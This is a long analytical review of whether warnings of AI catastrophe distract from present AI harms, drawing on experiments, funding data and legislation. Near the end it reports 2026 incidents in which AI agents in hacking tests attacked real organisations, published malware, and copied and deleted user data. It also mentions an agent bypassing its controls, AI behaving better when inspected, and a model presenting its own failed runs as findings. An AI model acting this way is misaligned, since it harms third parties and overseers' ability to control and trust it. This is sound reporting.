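In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would remove the boundary between the fields. Under it, research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, including discrimination and invasion of privacy as well as catastrophe. They reject two narrower definitions. One covers only or mainly catastrophic harm from future systems. The other treats AI safety as a branch of engineering and so leaves out philosophical arguments about what machines might want.

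Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument is that large and small harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because both kinds of material were in its training data, so it makes little sense for separate groups to study the two problems without reading each other's work. They therefore want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

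People worried about catastrophe might fear that it would get less attention in a broader field. Proponents of a broader field answer that catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if work on it reduced more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. Under a new definition, funders would therefore face the old disagreement about probabilities when choosing projects.

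*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines how broad the field already is, using mainly peer-reviewed research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential work, and kept 383 after screening. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system fail. Others covered deliberate attacks, systems that nobody can interpret, and robots or software agents that do dangerous things while learning. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, reports that about two-thirds of the reviewed papers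 proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk.

The search terms partly explain this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and someone who improves an image classifier's performance on blurred photographs may never have thought of the work as AI safety. The review also left out the online forums and many of the preprints where researchers most often discuss catastrophe. Like the 81 papers on existential risk that Bareis and colleagues studied, the review is a poor guide to what a typical AI safety researcher worries about, but it shows that plenty of technical safety work can be done without an opinion about superintelligence.

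A broad definition of "safety" also has drawbacks. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the term has expanded to include matters such as mental wellbeing. They find both benefits and drawbacks for research and policy, and do not say whether the change is progress. One possible drawback is that a company could truthfully report spending more on "AI safety" while spending less on the problem its audience has in mind.

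### On whose terms?

Soon after the statement on extinction, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*, asking who was setting the agenda. They observed that large AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, while saying they were investing heavily in AI safety. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies machines together with the people and institutions around them, could limit either current or potential dangers.

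STS scholars have since turned the question into a research project. In *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues examine which public values AI safety research expresses and how it describes what societies need. They see this research as helping to influence the direction of AI, so they also ask whether public money should support a different direction.

A more practical version of the sociotechnical approach comes from the study of industrial disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take their title from Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which argued that carmakers shared responsibility for crashes that they blamed on drivers. "AUC" is a common measure of how well a model performs in tests. They identify six lessons that organisations repeatedly fail to learn:

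- *Organisations underestimate risks.* A US healthcare model used past spending to predict which patients were most ill. Because less money went on black patients with the same conditions, it underestimated their needs.
- *Incentives favour growth over safety.* Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX had already worked on a military aircraft. The version on the MAX was different in important ways, pilots did not know this, and fatal crashes followed.
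- *Constant rushing uses up safety margins.* At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that factories could have enough power to meet their quotas.
- *Employees hide bad news, or managers reject it.* Silicon Valley Bank's own test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.
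- *Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system.* In July 2024 a badly formatted update to one security program crashed computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of Windows machines, but this was enough to ground flights and disrupt banks.
- *Designers push responsibility onto users.* After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

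Kroll and colleagues chose organisations that had already failed. Many other organisations rush, reward growth and discourage bad news without causing a disaster, so nobody can use the list to predict which AI company will have one. It is more useful for deciding what a regulator should inspect besides the model, such as whether a company's safety reviewers can stop a release.

Kroll and colleagues want to prevent both everyday failures and large-scale crises, but they "reject questions of risk 'from AI,' as a disaster in itself", because they think danger comes from how people, machines and organisations interact. Their cases do not require rejecting those questions. A company that released an AI system it could not control would probably have ignored several of the six lessons, but regulators would still need to know what the system itself could do.

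### Objections from both sides

STS critics have reason to fear that a joint field would absorb their criticism without giving anyone else more power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, accept that questions about power and legitimacy matter, but their definition of AI safety leaves out much of that work because it is not about reducing harm. A researcher in their broader field could count how many innocent people a police force's software flags, but would leave the question of who had the right to introduce it to another discipline.

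The accumulative hypothesis carries a similar danger if funders start to value work on present harms mainly for its contribution to human survival. Robert Williams's arrest was an injustice that deserves attention whether or not it weakened trust in American institutions or raised the risk of civilisational collapse.

Supporters of cooperation recognise some of these dangers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn of "superficial co-optation", in which each side mentions the other's concerns without changing its own methods or priorities. They prefer "critical bridging", which means working together on shared problems while stating openly where the two sides disagree. They also concede that confrontation may be more useful when a compromise would only make a company look responsible.

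A two-author study compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety to find shared problems. Both groups study unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems that nobody can interpret, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers also frequently involve affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost never do. The comparison is limited because one author classified every paper from its title and abstract. Still, the difference in involvement suggests that a joint project could well be judged on whether it has shifted any power by checking if the people a system affects can change what the researchers build.

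AI risk researchers worry that fixing present harms will not teach anyone how to control a much more capable system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several topics that almost only safety researchers study, including AI systems that improve themselves and models whose written reasoning does not match how they reached an answer. Making face recognition equally accurate for everyone would solve neither problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also acknowledge that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI agents. An AI system, unlike a faulty aircraft seal, might behave better when an inspector is watching.

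Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps, and that today's strict rules for aircraft inspections came from decades of learning from failures. This is a good reason to start with the systems people already use. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because the damage from each one was limited. If the first serious loss of control could be irreversible, researchers need to do some of the safety work on systems that have not yet caused that kind of harm.

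The two objections do not rule out every joint project. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of AI failures and near misses, modelled on the one pilots use. It could record both a false match by police software and an AI agent that bypassed its controls, and neither group would have to accept the other's forecasts. Control research would still need its own specialists and money. Even if it succeeded, it would not address much of the STS critique, because a government with perfect control of its AI could use it to spy on its critics.

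## What warnings of catastrophe do to public concern, funding and regulation

Proposals for joint work assume that people can take catastrophic risk seriously without neglecting present harms, which supporters of the distraction hypothesis doubt. Warnings of catastrophe could affect public concern, funding and regulation, but evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because people can worry about both kinds of harm at once, while funders have limited money and lawmakers have limited time.

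### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. All participants were American except 1,500 British people in Study 2.

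Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the subject matter would differ between groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

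In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. On a scale of 1 to 5, headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how much those ratings changed.

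| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5)** | Study 1: +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| **Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10)** | Study 2: +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| **Impact if they happen (1 to 10)** | Study 2: −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Five of the six differences are increases in concern, but only one is clearly more than chance.

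The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests a few striking results will appear by chance, so they repeated the measurement on a larger sample, and the fall disappeared. An estimate from the published figures puts the effect in Study 3 between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is possible, but not one as large as Study 2 suggested. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, whereas participants in Study 3 rated all of them.

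The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care much less about bias or job losses. However, they tested only one brief exposure, and someone who reads such headlines every week for years might react differently. Each participant also read headlines of only one kind or none, so the experiments could not test whether stories about extinction distract people by replacing stories about harms such as wrongful arrest, as they might in a newspaper with limited space.

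Arvind Narayanan, whose doubts about extinction forecasts appear above, said in response to the study that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He treated campaigners' influence on policy as a separate question from individuals' opinions, but thought events had not supported the worry about policy either.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

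Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the critics' complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
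- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Together the premises imply that it does distract, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

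Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in industries such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down, so AI executives' influence over policy probably comes from their money and existing power.

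The reply about companies' framing is less convincing. Swoboda and colleagues note that OpenAI whistleblowers complained in 2024 about agreements that allegedly stopped employees from telling regulators about safety risks. They infer that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can, as a critic would expect, welcome vague warnings about the distant future while suppressing specific ones about its own products.

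On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Tech Policy Press treats "safety" in that order as a *boundary object*, an STS term for an idea loose enough that groups who define it differently can still work together on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models.

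Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

Part of their case rests on indicators from 2023. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. In a simple statistical model of the searches, interest in existential risk had little or no effect on most related topics. It was associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer for copyright. The model assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of interest,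 which is unlikely. Grants also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a grant of $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations can take many months to arrange a grant, so the August award is weak evidence of how they reacted to a statement published in May.

All this evidence shows that present harms continued to get attention. It does not show how much they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, and the distraction hypothesis is about that difference. Still, critics made the claim, so they need to supply evidence for it. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

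### Where the money goes

Funders' figures support Ahmed's claim that work based on the promise of AGI receives far more money than work on everyday harms. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year.

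Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and Coefficient is by far the biggest. The bulletin's funding estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The true totals are somewhat lower because some of these organisations fund one another.

The largest comparable effort on AI's social effects is Humanity AI. Ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first awards from the coalition's shared fund, which included $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, two of the best-known critics of the industry. The first 12 grantees received a total of $8 million.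 Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, was 20 times that total. European sums are smaller still, judging by European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

The comparison is rough because neither total includes university and government funding for research on discrimination and labour, and because the categories overlap. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large among private donors.

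A large funding gap between work on AI catastrophe and work on present harms does not show that one takes money from the other. Funding for both has grown since 2023, when ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also support global health and farm animal welfare. If they stopped worrying about AI catastrophe, those causes would be more likely to benefit than research on biased hiring software.

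Higher salaries in AI safety could still draw away computer scientists who might have studied discrimination. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to budget for such salaries so that they can compete for talent. Roytburg and Miller found that many researchers had used terms from both fields, so moving between them is probably feasible. Records of where these researchers worked before and after funding increased would show whether they moved.

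### Why surveys cannot settle what happens to agendas

Policy depends on the few people who decide what to discuss. A minister planning a summit might give three out of four sessions to catastrophic risk even if every survey showed that voters cared more about their jobs. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the headline experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals, but leave open how the warnings affect agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

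In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the real consequences of AI and its speculative risks. They argue that prominent international efforts, such as Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, prioritized technical safety and catastrophe despite plentiful evidence of harm. Drawing partly on STS, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories covering individuals, society and the living world.

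The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that researchers had documented a great deal. It cannot show that governments overlooked this work, because they analysed academic papers and not the agendas of the meetings they criticise. Measuring a gap in visibility would require counting both.

The summit offers some support for their view. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, since climate summits also concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to others. The explanation would be more persuasive if Britain had then passed a law on bias and misinformation, but it still has no general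 AI law.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that the media can influence opinion most about new technologies, because few people have much experience of them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists focused more than researchers did on tangible matters such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental damage. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh among the risks discussed in academic papers but was more prominent in the news. Critics therefore have less reason to worry about news coverage than if it had mainly been about extinction.

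### What companies did when laws were on the table

Burrell suspected that fear of future AI helps companies escape regulation now. If so, companies should accept rules about remote catastrophes more readily than rules about present harms. Two measures allow a partial test. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties, and made them liable if they failed to. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, has separate chapters on catastrophic risks, copyright and transparency.

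| Company | Its leader's warnings | SB 1047 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| **Google** | Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Signed |
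| **Meta** | Its leaders did not sign the extinction statement | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| **xAI** | Its founder, Elon Musk, signed the 2023 pause letter | Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

xAI behaved as the critics would predict. It accepted the rules on catastrophe and called the copyright provisions overreach. Google and OpenAI did not, because they fought a bill aimed squarely at the kind of danger their leaders had warned about. Meta opposed SB 1047 as well, although its leaders had not joined the warnings.

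Critics could reply that companies like to talk about catastrophe but dislike binding rules on it. This is plausible and fits Hanna and Bender's complaint that politicians settled for voluntary promises. But it changes the prediction. If companies resist all costly rules, the warnings are not needed to explain why they resist rules on present harms, and may have made no difference.

Tech Policy Press compared the wording of SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, with the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included protection from discrimination in its idea of safety. A model that was safe under the bill could still fail the blueprint's test. Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly for a reason similar to the critics' own complaint about neglected risks. He objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous.

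California passed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that met federal or European rules as having complied. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, OpenAI had opposed earlier bills of this kind but later endorsed one in Illinois that also requires outside audits from 2028. It hoped a few large states would in effect set a national standard. Companies may accept a rule because it costs them little or because they prefer one standard to many, whatever they believe about extinction.

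In Europe, companies also tried to limit the AI Act. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Later that year the French start-up Mistral lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation instead. The Act kept rules for these models, including extra duties for any that pose "systemic" risks.

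These duties, which address the gravest risks, took effect in August 2025, before most of the rules on uses such as hiring and credit. A critic might have feared this order. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on those uses by up to 16 months, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement the following spring to simplify parts of the Act. However, the Commission cited the lack of technical standards and the burden on business as reasons for the delay, and the Act's earliest bans, in force from February 2025, covered present practices such as social scoring.

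### The attempt to block state laws

Despite years of warnings about extinction, American states have passed far more AI laws on present harms than on catastrophe, mostly concerning children, patients and prices. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, of which 14 dealt with companion chatbots and at least six with health insurers' use of AI. California and New York already regulated frontier developers' safety plans, and Illinois was the only other state about to do so, though Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at these companies.

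But Brennen also describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection", the kind of law that critics focused on present harms most want. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* likewise found that states were abandoning broad laws for narrow ones on particular harms.

Colorado is the example that best fits the STS prediction. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. Musk had supported a bill on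 catastrophic risk, but his company went to court against this law on discrimination.

The wider campaign against state AI laws fits it less well. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order was motivated by a wish for light regulation rather than a fear of extinction, and the administration has also opposed state laws on frontier models. Amodei, who warns of catastrophe more often than most executives, had publicly argued against the moratorium.

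Companies seeking relief from state laws have relied more on rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes policy submissions in which these companies offered voluntary cooperation in return for lighter rules and presented AI as vital to national security. They did mention severe risks, but as dangers that America must master before its adversaries exploit them. Warnings used this way encourage faster development, so critics are right to ask what a speaker wants done about the danger. *The Closing Window* (2026), which favours restraint, is similarly pessimistic about the industry, predicting that companies will lobby against limits on advanced AI as they do against current regulation.

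A draft bill of June 2026 shows how regulation could trade one set of concerns for another. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would require audits of leading laboratories twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress had passed it, people worried about catastrophe would have gained federal audits, and consumers would have lost some state protections. Even so, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

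The sponsors' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would still let them regulate the companies that use AI. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, wants to rewrite it so that stronger state laws stay in force. Either version would take more power from states over frontier safety than over everyday discrimination, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis suggests.

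The timing of Colorado's retreat also fits poorly with the hypothesis that warnings of extinction crowd out concern about discrimination. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy described the public as having stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. If the hypothesis were right, that spring should have been a good time for laws against discrimination. One spring in one country is a crude test, since lawsuits and federal threats were working against such laws, but those pressures explain Colorado's decision without reference to warnings of catastrophe.

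### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

An STS critic can fairly cite this as a case where a public body with a mandate to study grave dangers stopped studying a documented one. But the institute also set up a new team to study criminal misuse of AI, and fraud and child abuse are present harms. The change looks more like a choice of security over equality than of the future over the present. Dividing AI risks into present and future obscures this, because the institute replaced bias with other harms that people already suffer.

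### When ignorance becomes an argument against rules

Uncertainty can serve industry more directly if it becomes a reason not to regulate. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, starts from a distinction much like Wynne's between risk and deeper uncertainty. Howell argues that generative AI adapts constantly and enters human systems that nobody fully understands, so rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and she prefers rules for specific uses, compensation for people who are harmed, and insurance.

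Her premise is sound, and STS scholars have defended it for decades. They draw a different conclusion because they ask who will suffer while society learns, and whether those people agreed to it. The premise also applies only to unforeseeable harms. Arrests based solely on a face recognition match, for example, could be forbidden without knowing every consequence of the technology. For unforeseeable harms, White and Lidskog advise limiting damage whatever its cause, which is a form of prevention that requires no forecast.

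An insurer needs some idea of how likely and how large a loss will be before it can set a premium, and Howell says this knowledge is missing. Compensation is also useless after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or receive it. Bengio, too, wants insurance, alongside licences. His "evidence dilemma" starts from similar ignorance, but he does not treat it as a reason to wait.

Howell argues against preventive rules on the grounds that AI's impacts are unknown, which is the use of the "unknown impacts" framing that its critics fear. Howell's report is not evidence that warnings of extinction lead to this argument. It mentions fears for human survival as one reason governments have considered regulation, and then opposes the kind they chose.

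### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development so that safety measures could improve, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. Companies would not be expected to offer to slow down if their warnings of catastrophe were only advertising. Six days after the essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as xAI is now known) and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to restrain competition, which would make subscriptions worth less.

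The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation, but they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

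The claims are still allegations, and the four public statements of agreement have not yet produced a slowdown. But if the companies did slow down, they would give up some of the progress they sell, which is hard to explain as hype. The episode gives much stronger support to another of the STS critics' concerns, that companies are making this decision in private. The plaintiffs' lawyer has different aims but raises the same objection. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between the laboratories or "at least enable" them, and said the government would not need to take part. A few executives would then decide how fast AI advances for everyone. An agreement among today's leaders could also protect them from competition with each other and, if it spread, from newcomers.

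### What data would decide

The legal record supports a modest version of the critics' claim. Some companies and officials, including xAI and the British government, have accepted rules on grave dangers while resisting or dropping protections against discrimination. Most of the other events have simpler explanations, such as the cost of regulation, competition with China or a president's dislike of state laws.

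A better test would compare proposals that differ only in the kind of harm they address. Researchers could collect companies' letters and lobbying records on AI bills, estimate the cost of complying with each bill, and see whether companies oppose rules on present harms more strongly than equally expensive rules on catastrophe. Comparing SB 1047 with Colorado's Act cannot answer this question, because the two measures placed different burdens on different companies.

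Researchers could use the burst of warnings in the spring of 2023 to test the effect on agendas. They could count the hours that legislative committees spent on discrimination, surveillance and labour before and after it, and compare countries where the warnings received heavy coverage with countries where they did not. If the hours fell only where coverage was heavy, the distraction hypothesis would have its first strong evidence of an effect on agendas. If they rose along with the hours on catastrophe, Häggström's picture of a growing subject would be closer to the truth. The comparison would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of GPT-4, which appeared in the same weeks and gave legislators other reasons to talk about AI.

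## Whether catastrophic AI risk is still speculative

When Gebru and her co-writers complained about "hypothetical risks" in March 2023, nobody had documented an AI agent breaking into a real organisation's computers while pursuing a task of a different kind. Several did so in 2026. How far this supports warnings of catastrophe depends on which part of the argument it bears on. The claim that AI could escape human control and do enormous damage has five links:

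- *Capability:* AI systems can do things that would be dangerous if nobody controlled them.
- *Autonomy:* they carry out long tasks with little or no supervision.
- *Unwanted behaviour:* they sometimes do harm that neither their makers nor their users asked for.
- *Loss of control:* people cannot stop or correct them.
- *Large-scale damage:* the result is a catastrophe, not an accident that people can repair.

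Häggström's premises mostly concern capability and unwanted behaviour. By December 2026 there was good evidence for the first three links. There was also some evidence that people can fail to notice a misbehaving system, but no evidence of catastrophic damage.

### How capable the systems are, and how fast they improve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a system completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a figure of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long and the test had become too easy. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving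 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Those abilities matter because a system that helps build its successor could speed up later AI development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

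The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's reputation, the kind of trust Ahmed and her colleagues found throughout the field.

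If the pace of AI research doubles and then stays constant, a company makes six years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in three years, which is not yet an explosion. If AI's help grows so that the pace doubles again each year, the company makes 2 + 4 + 8, or 14, years' worth in the same time, and progress keeps accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a "naive extrapolation" of this second kind implies superintelligence within a year. The doubling is estimated from data, but its compounding is an inference. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though one may still exist. At a workshop described by Toner, Beers and colleagues in *When AI Builds AI*, some experts expected the use of AI in research to lead to a rapid acceleration that would make AI harder to understand and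 control, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software.

Performance on ordinary work gives the sceptics better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own office and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them set up an experiment so badly that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that a human colleague would have had to catch.

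*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. The tests are strong evidence that current systems cannot replace a research team, but weaker evidence that they are safe, because a system can do research carelessly and still be good at breaking into computers.

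### What AI agents did in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened.

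In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it from there, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. The model copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the episode.

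Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. It disclosed the first three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) and regarded them as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

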